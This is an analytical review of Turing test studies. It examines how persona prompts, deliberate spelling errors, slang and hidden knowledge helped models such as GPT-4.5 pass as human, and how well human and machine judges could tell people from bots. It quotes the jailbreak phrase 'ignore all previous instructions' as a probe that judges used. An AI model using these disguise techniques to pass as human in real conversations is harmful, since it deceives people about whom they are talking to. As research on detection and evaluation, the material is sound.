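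GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds with a persona prompt that didn't tell it to misspell words, swear or tease the judge, so those instructions are evidently not necessary. Both prompts include youth, brevity, loose punctuation, some slang and limited knowledge, which makes these features better candidates for any shared cause of the prompts' success. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and format also differed.

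GPT-4.5's character didn't have to resemble the real people it competed with. The character was 19 and the Prolific participants were 39 on average, yet Prolific judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in three out of four rounds.

Judges could excuse Eugene Goostman's limitations because of the character's age. The 19-year-old persona's ignorance has almost the opposite purpose. It hides the model's breadth of knowledge, which far exceeds most people's and could reveal that it is a machine. The persona's age may still help a little as an excuse, because a teenager who shrugs off a question seems less suspicious than a professor who does.

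The two prompts also differ in their stated goals. The short one tells the model to convince the judge, while the long one tells it not to try very hard. An eager witness might well seem more machine-like than an indifferent one, so the goal could have affected the results.

The 37-point rise for GPT-4.5 therefore shows only the combined effect of the persona prompt's instructions. The prompt has separate headings for personality and linguistic style, so it would have been easy to give a model one without the other, but the three-party study tested only the complete version. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes another experiment with and without a persona, using a much smaller model. It has the same limitation, because its prompt combined instructions for typing errors, hesitation, sarcasm, emojis and personal anecdotes.

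UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news article about the three-party study, reports a more specific explanation from Bergen, that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. That may be right, but the experiment didn't vary mistakes separately from anything else. (The article also states that every model received a persona, although GPT-4o did not.)

The 37-point difference also comes from comparing a bare instruction with one of the best personas Jones and Bergen could find. They had revised Dragon repeatedly after reading transcripts and verdicts from the public website. Before the three-party study, they tried five prompts on seven models and kept the prompt and the two models that did best. An average persona would presumably help less. Several of the 2023 prompts also gave GPT-4 a personality and a way of writing, and GPT-4 passed in fewer than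 40% of games with most of those that have published results.

This search for a good prompt also matters because the researchers worked out what would seem human to a judge, and the models then carried it out. Bergen says in the UC San Diego article that models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The results with the short prompt support this, at least for the models of that time. That prompt included the fact that GPT-4.5 was in a Turing test and what it had to achieve, but GPT-4.5 still lost almost two rounds in three.

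### Spelling mistakes to order

Jones and Bergen came closest to isolating a single cue in the public test. They took three prompts and changed only how many spelling and grammar errors GPT-4 should make. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* gives these pass rates:

| Prompt | Told to make more errors | Told to make fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Sardonic", second version | Few: 24% of 90 games | None: 20% of 90 games |
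| "TikTok", first version | Many: 39% of 90 games | Some: 12% of 16 games |
| "TikTok", second version (Dragon) | Some: 50% of 855 games | Few: 35% of 57 games |

The version with more errors did better in all three comparisons, and Jones and Bergen conclude that encouraging errors generally helped. The evidence is weaker than that result suggests. A difference of 4 percentage points over 90 games per version could easily be chance. The 12% in the second row is two successes in 16 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 36%.

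Dragon's 50% against 35% is the most informative comparison. Dragon's rate is precise, but its rival played only 57 games, so the rival's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 48%. Dragon also did far better than another near-copy, which had the same prompt and level of errors and differed only in temperature, but passed in just 30% of 80 games. Temperature had little effect with the other prompts, so such a large gap is surprising. Perhaps Dragon beat both near-copies partly because it met so many first-time judges, in which case the spelling comparison exaggerates the effect of spelling.

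The "TikTok" witness made many errors and had a pass rate of 39%. Dragon, a lightly edited and less informal version, had a pass rate of 50%, so the results don't support a simple rule that more errors are better. Jones and Bergen write that small edits often had unexpected effects, and that similar changes to other prompts didn't help.

These levels also describe only what the models were told to do, and a model told to make "some" errors might make hardly any in a short conversation. Spelling errors probably help a machine seem human somewhat, since all three comparisons show an effect in the same direction, but the test is too uneven to estimate its size.

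### What the model contributes

The rate depends on the model as well as the persona. In the three-party study, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had the same persona, but judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its rounds and LLaMa in only 56%. With about 250 rounds each, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Without the persona, the two models did about equally well, with GPT-4.5 at 36% and LLaMa at 38%. The persona added 37 points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for LLaMa. If every round is treated as independent, a difference that large between the gains would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. The most likely reason for it is that GPT-4.5 was better at playing a character, for example at making a four-word answer fit both the question and the persona. But this prompt might also have happened to suit GPT-4.5, and a different persona might have favoured LLaMa. The study can't distinguish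 between these two explanations.

General ability did little to help models pass as human without a persona to guide how they used it. GPT-4o could write essays, solve equations and discuss almost any subject, but judges chose it over a real person about as often as they chose ELIZA. Jones and Bergen also found no significant advantage over ELIZA for GPT-4.5 without a persona, but they tested students and Prolific workers separately. When the two groups are combined, judges chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so GPT-4.5 probably did have a modest advantage.

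ELIZA's 23% is partly due to its faults, since some judges took it for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. A tie with ELIZA is therefore not as bad a result as it sounds, but it does mean that fluent, knowledgeable conversation wasn't enough to beat a program with neither quality.

A model can also learn a humanlike manner through training, without a persona prompt that describes it. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used GPT-5 to list the traits that seemed to distinguish the human witnesses from the machines in the transcripts of the three-party study. They then fitted a statistical model that combined 16 of these traits into a single score, with brief, casual replies carrying the most weight. They trained seven openly available models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, to prefer dialogue with high scores. The models' scores rose across this size range,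 with no clear relation between a model's size and its improvement.

In a separate evaluation, people talked to two chatbots side by side and more often perceived the one with this training as humanlike. Both chatbots played the same character, so the training made a difference beyond the character. However, because people compared two chatbots, the result doesn't show how often they would have picked the trained model over a real person. The training also changed many traits at once, just as a persona does.

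### Are these cheap tricks?

A sceptic can accept these win rates and still find them unimpressive. Judges don't expect an AI to write "ngl" or leave off its full stops, so the researchers told GPT-4.5 to do both. On this view, a well-chosen disguise won the test for GPT-4.5, as it won the first Loebner Prize for PC Therapist.

Jones and Bergen raise this objection themselves and answer it in two stages, first by defending the use of prompts. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. A language model without any prompt would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, making the prompt unnecessary, and Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that this is feasible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a model with a prompt hasn't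 really passed the test. It doesn't answer the sceptic, who doesn't object to prompts as such and would be just as unimpressed by a model trained to drop its full stops.

Jones and Bergen's second answer is that judges in a three-party test compare the machine with a real person, so seeming plausible isn't enough. The machine has to seem more human than at least half of the people it is compared with. They conclude that superficial tricks alone can't make a model succeed, though superficial faults can make it fail.

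That conclusion doesn't follow, because competing with real people makes a test harder only if judges compare the witnesses on something that matters. Suppose judges choose whichever witness leaves out full stops, and toss a coin if both do. If 40% of people leave them out and the machine always does, then in 100 rounds the machine wins all 60 against people who use full stops and half of the other 40. Its win rate is 80%, higher than GPT-4.5's, from one superficial habit.

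The three-party format rules out some tricks, such as saying as little as possible. The typical conversation in the study had about eight messages, roughly four from each side, so a witness who followed the persona and kept each reply under five words would give the judge fewer than twenty words to go on. A machine that says so little makes few mistakes, and in a two-party test that might be enough for the judge to call it human. In a three-party test, the judge also sees a human witness, who has every chance to be convincing. Saying little should therefore win a machine no more than about 50% of its rounds, unless the humans are putting judges off. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so judges must have found something in its messages more appealing than what the humans wrote.

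The persona also helps only a program that can follow it, and ELIZA cannot follow an instruction to be a laid-back teenager. Even a short, offhand reply has to make sense as an answer to whatever the judge has just typed. The gap between GPT-4.5 and LLaMa suggests that models differ in how well they manage this. But GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment, even though GPT-4 was more capable. Perhaps a model needs enough ability to stay in character while keeping up a five-minute conversation, and ability beyond that helps little.

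GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to be chosen over the real person more than half the time, as the sceptic says, but Jones and Bergen are right that the prompt only worked with a capable model. Their data aren't enough to tell whether judges who chose GPT-4.5 were responding to anything beyond its conversational style.

Jones and Bergen remark that the human witnesses might have matched the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving people those instructions would directly test the sceptic's view. If GPT-4.5's advantage came entirely from the manner its prompt prescribed, people who adopted the same manner should win about half of their rounds against it, instead of 27%.

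## What do judges ask, and what reasons do they give?

The judges in Jones and Bergen's three studies were more likely to ask witnesses about their day than to request the sonnet, sum or chess move that Turing imagined an interrogator requesting. Jones and Bergen labelled the kinds of question in each game's transcript and sorted the explanations that judges typed after their verdicts.

### The questions

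The figures for the public website come from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, which covers a sample of 783 games. Jones and Bergen also provide the figures for their 2024 experiment and the three-party study. In those two studies, a game could have several labels, so the shares may not add up to 100%.

| Type of question | Public website, 2023 | Two-party experiment, 2024 | Three-party study, 2026 |
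|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 27% | 36% | 61% |
| Social and emotional | – | 25% | 50% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Awareness of time, place and the game | 17% | – | 13% |
| Asking directly whether the witness is human | – | – | 19% |

(A dash means that the paper shows the share only in a chart, without a number.)

Small talk means questions about the witness's day, job or home. The social and emotional category covers requests for opinions, jokes or feelings, as well as insults and attempts to make the witness say something taboo. The knowledge and reasoning category includes asking "what is 4 * 28?" or the colour of an apple, having the witness spell "rickroll" backwards, and writing to the witness in a foreign language.

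The table's columns cover different kinds of judges, so they aren't comparable enough to show that judges gave up on quizzes as the models got better at them. The 2023 judges were volunteers who had found the website through social media and could play as often as they liked, whereas the later judges were paid workers or students. The kind of judge made a difference even within the 2026 study, where students asked more logic and maths questions and Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects.

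Judges in the three-party study also held two conversations per game, so every kind of question had twice as many chances to appear. That alone could explain much of the rise in small talk from 36% to 61%, and in social questions from 25% to 50%. In 2023 a plain "how are you" counted as small talk, but the 2024 scheme no longer counted it, so the 36% uses a narrower definition than the 27%.

Comparisons within a column are safer. Small talk was more common than knowledge questions in all three studies. The difference was slight in 2023 (27% to 23%), but in 2026 small talk was five times as common. Knowledge questions did not become more frequent when judges had two conversations instead of one, so the 2026 judges probably were less interested in them. The table can't show whether this was because the models had improved or because different people were asking.

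The 12% is also easy to misquote because the three-party paper gives it first as a share of games and later as the share of participants who asked such questions. Each judge played up to four rounds. If the same few judges asked every time, the share of judges would also be 12%, but if each of them asked only once, it could be above 40%.

A question's topic is a poor guide to the ability a judge is testing. A judge who asks what a witness does for a living, and then what it dislikes about the job, may be checking whether the answers are consistent, and the witness needs memory and some reasoning to keep them consistent. Jones and Bergen classify such questions as small talk. The 12% therefore counts open quizzing of the sort Turing described, and some of the other 88% of games must have tested understanding less directly.

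### The reasons

After each verdict, judges could explain it in their own words. This was optional on the public website, and judges gave only 709 reasons in the first 2,000 games, so the 2023 figures describe only the judges who chose to explain their verdicts.

| Kind of reason | Public website, 2023 | Two-party experiment, 2024 | Three-party study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic style | 35% | 43% | 27% |
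| Socio-emotional traits | 27% | 24% | – |
| Interactional dynamics | not a category | not a category | 23% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | – | 10% | – |

Linguistic style covers how a message is written, with reasons such as "they had a typo". Socio-emotional traits include humour, warmth, rudeness and personality. Interactional dynamics, a category new in 2026, covers how the exchange went. One judge wrote that "witness B kept avoiding questions" and another that "the conversation went smoother".

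The new category makes it hard to tell whether style really mattered less in 2026. In the 2024 scheme, deflecting a question came under socio-emotional traits and a seamless conversation came under linguistic style, so some of style's fall from 43% to 27% is probably due to relabelling.

The two coders in the 2024 experiment agreed on only about half of their labels for judges' reasons, but those labels were narrow. If one coder chose "too informal" and the other chose "forced persona", they would still agree that the reason was about linguistic style, so the broad categories in the table are probably more reliable than the narrow labels.

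In 2024, judges who judged a GPT model or a real person to be a machine most often wrote that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. Those who answered "human" most often mentioned a humanlike or informal tone, plausible replies, or mistakes in spelling and grammar, so informality was a common reason for both verdicts.

Judges' reasons often conflict in this way. On the public website, judges called witnesses machines for being too formal or too informal, for writing too much or too little, and for grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. The labels for machine verdicts also include both knowing too much and knowing too little, excessive politeness and rudeness, and replying too fast and too slowly. In two of the conversations that Jones and Bergen print, judges who were completely certain of their verdicts drew opposite conclusions from slow replies.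 One judged GPT-4 to be human because it "Took a while ti Google Addis ababa". The other judged a person to be a machine, partly because of the "Long time for responses".

Jones and Bergen take the conflicting reasons from the website to mean that the right style is subtle and that no single style will convince every judge. The reasons may still be consistent, because a judge may have a rough idea of how casually a stranger writes online and suspect anyone who is much more or less casual than that. The complaints may also be about different witnesses, since the website had 45 language-model versions with a variety of prompts. This second explanation fits the 2024 results less well, because both GPT models had the same prompt and judges still cited both too much and too little informality.

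In 2023, judges often cited slang and abbreviations when they mistook a machine for a human. They rarely mentioned informal tone when they correctly identified a real person, perhaps because the machines, whose prompts told them to be casual, used more slang than the people did. With real people, judges more often mentioned a believable backstory. Some human witnesses pretended to be AI, and some judges gave that as their reason for answering "human".

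The 10% for knowledge and reasoning understates how often judges cared about understanding, because the scheme counts only explicit remarks about facts, logic or confusion in that category. When judges identified ELIZA as a machine, they mostly cited unnatural responses and a lack of awareness of context. These can reflect a failure to understand, as when a program answers a question about dinner with "Please go on". But the scheme puts unnatural responses under socio-emotional traits, and replies that make no sense in context under situational awareness. Plausible replies, a common reason for "human" verdicts, also count as socio-emotional.

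ELIZA's results also show that judges' reasons depend on which witnesses they meet. Judges noticed when a witness was incoherent, but they had little reason to mention coherence when comparing GPT-4 with a human, since both could follow the conversation. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* leaves open whether judges turned to style because the models were already intelligent enough, or because style and feeling stand out more in any conversation. The reasons alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, although the complaints about ELIZA fit the first somewhat better.

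Many of the reasons judges give don't mention a cue. Judges in the three-party study gave reasons such as "can just tell" and "I don't know why, it feels right". Citing a "humanlike tone" is hardly more informative, because it restates the verdict.

### Do judges know what swayed them?

Judges write their reasons after they have decided, and psychologists have doubted for half a century that people can reliably explain their own judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

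In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a foreign accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent and mannerisms irritating and tended to think that these had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made these seem irritating. A judge in a Turing test could easily make the same mistake. Someone who already suspects that the witness is a machine may find its slang forced, while someone who likes the witness may find the same slang natural. This would produce the kind of conflicting reasons that Jones and Bergen collected.

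Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their judgments by drawing on common beliefs about what usually causes such judgments. They found that outsiders who only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. If judges produce their reasons this way, the figures for linguistic style partly reflect a widespread belief that AI writes formally and people make typos. The reasons could still be correct, since judges who hold that belief may well act on it. But judges would not report an influence that seemed silly to them, such as a slight preference for the conversation on the left of the screen.

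Later critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately what they are paying attention to, especially while still working on a task, but are less reliable when researchers ask them to explain themselves afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned the stockings experiment itself. Shoppers may have gone along the row comparing each pair with the one before and favoured the latest. Position would then have affected their choice only through those comparisons, so a shopper who denied choosing by position would have been telling the truth.

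Judges in a Turing test are better placed to explain their decisions than many of the people in this debate. They are describing one short conversation that has just ended, and a typing error is something they either saw or didn't. A remark such as "they had a typo" is therefore good evidence that the judge noticed a typo, but weaker evidence that the judge relied on it.

Judges' confidence is another reason for caution. In the 2024 experiment, more confident judges were more often right about ELIZA. This relation was weaker for the GPT models and reversed for human witnesses, about whom more confident judges were more often wrong. This suggests that judges had a poor sense of how good their evidence was, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about their own reasons.

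### What the persona adds

The persona prompt is a way to check judges' stated reasons without relying on anyone's explanation. Judges said they went by style and personality, and when Jones and Bergen used the prompt to change GPT-4.5's style and personality, its win rate roughly doubled. There would be no particular reason to expect such a large effect if the stated reasons had nothing to do with the real causes.

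The two pieces of evidence aren't fully independent, because the earlier Dragon prompt drew on feedback from judges. That prompt's success is some evidence that the judges' reasons were informative. But Jones and Bergen chose the most successful of many prompts, so they could have found a good one even if every explanation had been worthless.

The agreement also holds only for broad categories. Because the persona changed so much at once, its success supports the general claim that manner sways judges, but doesn't show that any particular judge was right to credit a typo or a joke. It doesn't show that manner matters more than knowledge either, because the prompt also limited how much the model appeared to know.

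### Ten million guesses

Researchers can also get around the problem by recording what people do in a conversation and seeing how verdicts vary with it. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human or Not?*, using an online game from AI21 Labs. In one month, more than 1.5 million people played and made over 10 million guesses. Each chat lasted two minutes. Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each played a character with a name, a job and a city, and some had instructions to misspell words or to leave if the other player offended them.

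Players guessed correctly in 68% of the two-minute games. They recognized human partners 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.87, a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

Every player in the game had to judge whether their partner was human, and the partner was usually judging them too, so many players tried to prove that they were human. They swore, gave controversial opinions, or mentioned the timer and the background colour of the screen, which they assumed a bot couldn't see. To catch bots, they asked about personal history and feelings, switched languages, or asked their partner to spell a word backwards. Some bots that claimed to speak only English gave themselves away by replying sensibly to messages in other languages.

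Personal subjects were common. Jannai and colleagues analysed 650,000 chats with bots about relationships and 400,000 about opinions and preferences, compared with 2,500 about geopolitical conflicts. These counts don't only reflect what players chose to ask, because the game suggested random opening lines. Asking about relationships, opinions or religion made almost no difference to how often players recognized a bot, but when they discussed geopolitical conflicts, they recognized bots 68% of the time.

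Jannai and colleagues also compared players who behaved in different ways. The last column of the table shows the share of human partners who correctly judged that the player was human.

| What the player did | Recognized a human partner | Recognized a bot | Was taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 73% | 60% | 73% |
| Was very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 69.2% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.7% |
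| Asked for things that AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 85.1% |
| Used phrases typical of AI | 80.5% | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | – |

Very polite players answered "human" more often whoever they were talking to, so they were right more often about people and wrong more often about bots. They were also slightly worse at telling the two apart, with a d′ of 0.93, compared with about 1.05 for rude players and for players who made requests that AI usually refuses.

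All five groups had a higher d′ than players overall, perhaps because the overall figure includes many chats in which too little happened for anyone to judge or for the researchers to classify. If so, comparing the groups with one another is fairer than comparing them with the average, and the differences between the groups are small.

The last column is more useful for finding out what sways a verdict. Partners took rude players for human 87% of the time and very polite players 69% of the time. Vulgar bots also passed more often than bots in general, in 48% of games compared with 40%. These results come from verdicts rather than judges' explanations, but they match the reasons given in Jones and Bergen's studies, where judges named impoliteness as a sign of a person and excessive politeness as a sign of a machine.

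But Jannai and colleagues did not assign players to be rude. People who swear at strangers probably also write more casually, and their partners may have been responding to that. The same problem affects the result for spelling. In 26,000 chats with bots in which the human player commented on spelling, players recognized the bot only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players had spotted a mistake and concluded that their partner was human. This is plausible, because some bots had instructions to make mistakes, but the data only show that players guessed slightly less accurately in chats where they commented on spelling.

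Some players tried to pass for bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. Partners still judged players who used such phrases to be human 75% of the time, slightly more often than average, while bots that used similar phrases passed as human only 32% of the time. Players evidently took the same phrase as a joke in some conversations and a giveaway in others, so they must have relied on other cues in the conversation to tell humans from bots.

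## Do the cues judges trust separate humans from machines?

People who chat with strangers online seldom find out which ones were human, so they can go on trusting a cue that doesn't work. The simplest way to check a cue is to count how often judges were right when they asked a certain type of question or gave a certain type of reason.

### Accuracy by question and by reason

In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, judges were right in about 60% of all games. They were right more often when they asked about human experiences (75%), asked logic or maths questions (78%) or accused the witness of being an AI (80%), so all three approaches look promising.

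Questions about human experience were associated with correct verdicts in 2024, but in the three-party study, Jones and Bergen found them among the least useful things a judge could ask, along with questions about the weather. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen suggest that models handle questions about experience easily because their training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their face. But GPT-4 had learned from the same kind of text, so this doesn't explain the 2024 result.

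ELIZA, which can't describe falling in love, may be part of the answer. It was the witness in a quarter of the 2024 games but in 13% of the 2026 rounds. The people asking also differed. In the 2026 study, students picked the right witness in 61% of rounds and Prolific workers in 47%, and the students did better with nearly every kind of question. The two groups also favoured different questions, so a question could look good or bad because of who tended to ask it.

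Jones and Bergen call the 2024 figures purely correlational, since a judge who accuses a witness of being a machine has often already decided. The success of jailbreaks is also hard to interpret. They may work by pushing a model out of its usual kind of conversation, or judges who are already good at the game may be more likely to use them.

The 2024 figures also come from few games. Only 13% of judges, about 52 people, asked any question about knowledge or reasoning. Even if all 52 had asked about logic or maths, an observed accuracy of 78% would mean the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Researchers would have to tell randomly chosen judges to ask a question to find out whether it helps. Jones and Bergen recommend this but did not do it.

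Judges' reasons are a little more informative than their questions, because a judge who gives a reason has at least noticed the cue. In the 2026 study, judges were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness dealt with questions ("Witness B always asks question back") or something a witness didn't know ("They didn't know something that any AI should know"). Both make sense given the machines in the study. ELIZA turns questions back by design, and the persona prompt told models to do it sometimes. Ignorance would have been a good sign of a person when the other witness was a language model without a persona, which had no instruction to hide its knowledge. It should have been much less useful against GPT-4.5 with its persona, which did have that instruction. Jones and Bergen don't break down accuracy by both reason and machine, so readers can't check this from the published figures.

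### Colloquial Finnish

A test in Finland linked each verdict more closely to the cue behind it. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a three-party test in Finnish, which they had predicted it would fail. They expected this because models learn from far less Finnish than English, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the standard written language, and Finns are heavy users of AI. They also drew on an earlier experiment of the same design, in which even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

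Thirty-six people completed the test, each playing judge and witness at the same time. In each round, a judge wrote a question and saw one answer from a person and one from the model. The judge then chose the answer they thought was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote down a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

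Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model, asked it to suggest a persona prompt, and used the result. The prompt describes a Finn aged 18 to 35 who wants to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. This character writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, uses everyday expressions, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's, so judges couldn't use length as a cue.

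The score is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so 1 means always right, −1 means always wrong and 0 is chance level. A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counted as undecided. Of the 178 round-by-round verdicts, 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, for a score of −0.02. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, for a score of 0.03.

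The prediction therefore failed, although 36 final verdicts can't rule out a moderate ability to spot the model. The true score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.36. Averaging each judge's rounds gives a narrower range, from about −0.21 to 0.15. The result also bears on Bergen's suggestion that models may be unable to work out what would make them seem human. GPT-5.2 evidently could, at least when someone asked it to write the instructions first. (Its persona resembles the ones that researchers had already published, so it may have learned some of this from them.)

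The overall score of nearly zero hides large differences between cues. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 judgments by what the judge had gone by:

| Basis of the judgment | Judgments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
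| Contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right, a result very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The advantage for signs of a personal self is less certain (p = 0.043), and the advantage for habits of language models falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.059), although one of the paper's tables lists it as significant. The two researchers initially disagreed on the category for 69 of the judgments, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. The judges scored at chance overall only because of the 58 judgments based on language. The other 120 judgments alone would have scored about 0.13.

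Most of the errors came from treating *puhekieli*, or colloquial Finnish, as a sign of a human. Judges cited it in 23 judgments, always as evidence of a human, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In 15 of the 17 definite verdicts, the more colloquial answer had come from the model, so the opposite rule would have been far more accurate.

The cue was probably reversed because the model was instructed to use everyday expressions, while people writing answers for a university study had no such instruction and may have taken more care. In earlier experiments, where people imitated members of other groups, language had consistently been the judges' most accurate cue, because outsiders struggle to write the way members do. The judges in this test relied on the same cue, but the model doesn't have that difficulty.

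Segersven and Henttonen print an exchange that may help explain the puzzle about human experiences. A judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised not worrying so much about what others think, and the other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and mentioned neither piece of advice. The method used in the American studies would count this as a question about experience, but the judge decided on style. Such questions may have been associated with poor verdicts in the three-party study partly because judges paid little attention to the content of the answers.

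Judges who relied at least once on signs of a personal self, which were the better evidence, were also less confident in their final verdicts than judges who never did.

### Teammates nobody suspected

The Finnish judges knew that one of the two answers came from a machine, but participants in the experiment described in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* believed that their teammates were other participants. The researchers put 786 participants into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. Some groups were all human, some contained one AI agent and some contained two. The groups ranked equipment for surviving in winter, debated a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. The researchers asked only after the discussion whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option.

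Participants labelled 32% of the AI agents and 28% of the humans as AI. The resulting d′ of 0.12 is too close to zero to rule out chance. Participants did rate the agents slightly lower for humanness, a statistically reliable difference of 5.1 versus 5.4 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have noticed a faint difference that rarely changed whether they labelled a partner as AI.

The researchers then used software to count the kinds of words in each teammate's messages, and also measured the variety of vocabulary and the time between messages. From these measurements they fit two statistical models, one predicting whether a teammate was a human or a machine and the other predicting which of the two participants said it was.

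| | Model of true identity | Model of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over guessing from overall proportions (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Chance of ranking a random pair correctly | 98% | 53% |

The second row shows how often each model puts a random pair of teammates in the right order. For one AI and one human teammate, the first model gives the AI a higher "machine" score 98% of the time. For one teammate whom participants called AI and one whom they called human, the second model's order matches those labels 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In groups with a single AI agent, the first model identified it among the three members in 95% of cases. The researchers had not used these groups' data to fit the model, and it did equally well without timing information.

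The most revealing feature is conversationality, the software's count of words typical of casual speech, such as "yeah" and "okay". A teammate who scored one standard deviation higher had about 21% lower odds of being called AI but, other features being equal, about eleven times the odds of being AI (a rough estimate, with a plausible range from 3 to 35). The researchers had told the agents to write casually, with contractions, hesitations and the occasional slip, and the agents seem to have done so more than people do. As in Finland, the machines overproduced a feature that participants took as a sign of a human.

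Speed was another unreliable cue. Participants who called a teammate AI often used words like "fast" and "quick" to explain why, and quick replies made that verdict somewhat more likely. But the agents checked the chat only about every 25 seconds and then replied half the time. In groups with one agent, reply times didn't reliably distinguish it from the people, and across all groups the agents replied more slowly than the people did.

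The first model learned from hundreds of labelled examples of agents that all followed similar prompts, training that no participant had. Its success shows that the text contained evidence, but not that a person could have found it in a single chat. The second model's failure doesn't mean that participants relied on bad cues. They were busy with a task and had no reason to look for a machine, and many may simply have guessed when asked. The researchers also conclude that participants were uniformly poor at detection, with no skilled minority. That goes too far, because each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell skill from luck.

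### How much evidence is in the transcripts?

The agents in that experiment shared a recognizable manner, so ordinary Turing test transcripts may contain less evidence. Two papers from 2026 examine this using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party test, excluding rounds with very short conversations. The original judges had picked the human in 55% of these pairs.

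In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave the transcripts to machine judges. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, did best and was right 89% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Older and smaller models did no better than the human judges, and some did worse.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | similar | similar |
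| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The last column matters most because machines with a persona are the ones that pass. The persona didn't affect GPTZero, but it misled the two language models nearly as badly as it misled people. Each model lost more than 35 percentage points but stayed slightly above chance, while the human judges fell below it.

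Hager and colleagues attribute this to how the detectors work. GPTZero estimates how predictable each successive piece of text is to a language model. Text from a language model tends to be more predictable than a person's, and a persona that changes the slang and punctuation apparently leaves this pattern in place. The language models respond to meaning and manner, as people do, so a persona can fool them in the same way. The ranking was reversed for ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized every time but GPTZero recognized in only 59% of its rounds, presumably because a person wrote ELIZA's stock phrases and they lack a language model's statistical pattern.

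So the transcripts of successful machines do contain strong evidence that they are machines, but people may be unable to perceive much of it. Nobody reading a chat can tell that its words are, on average, slightly too predictable. This weakens the case against the judges, because missing a statistical pattern is different from misusing a cue, as judges do when they take colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

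There are other reasons not to treat 89% or 78% as the score a careful person should have reached. The most successful language models came out after the models they were judging, and may have been trained on text from them. Jones and Bergen had also put the transcripts online in April 2025, so a later model might even have been trained on the conversations themselves. And not every statistical method worked. DetectGPT, an open tool based on a similar idea to GPTZero, scored 46%. A simple classifier that looked only at how often witnesses used each word scored 47%, which suggests that no short list of telltale words would have enabled the judges to identify the humans reliably.

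### Noticing a cue and weighing it

The other paper, *HAL*, suggests that a judge can notice the right cues and still combine them badly. When Hasan and colleagues showed GPT-5 both conversations in each pair and asked which witness was human, it was right 65% of the time. They then had GPT-5 rate each conversation separately on 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style". A simple statistical model picked the human from these ratings and was right 77% of the time. The same method raised accuracy from 54% to 71% with GPT-4.1, and from 39% to 71% with one small open model.

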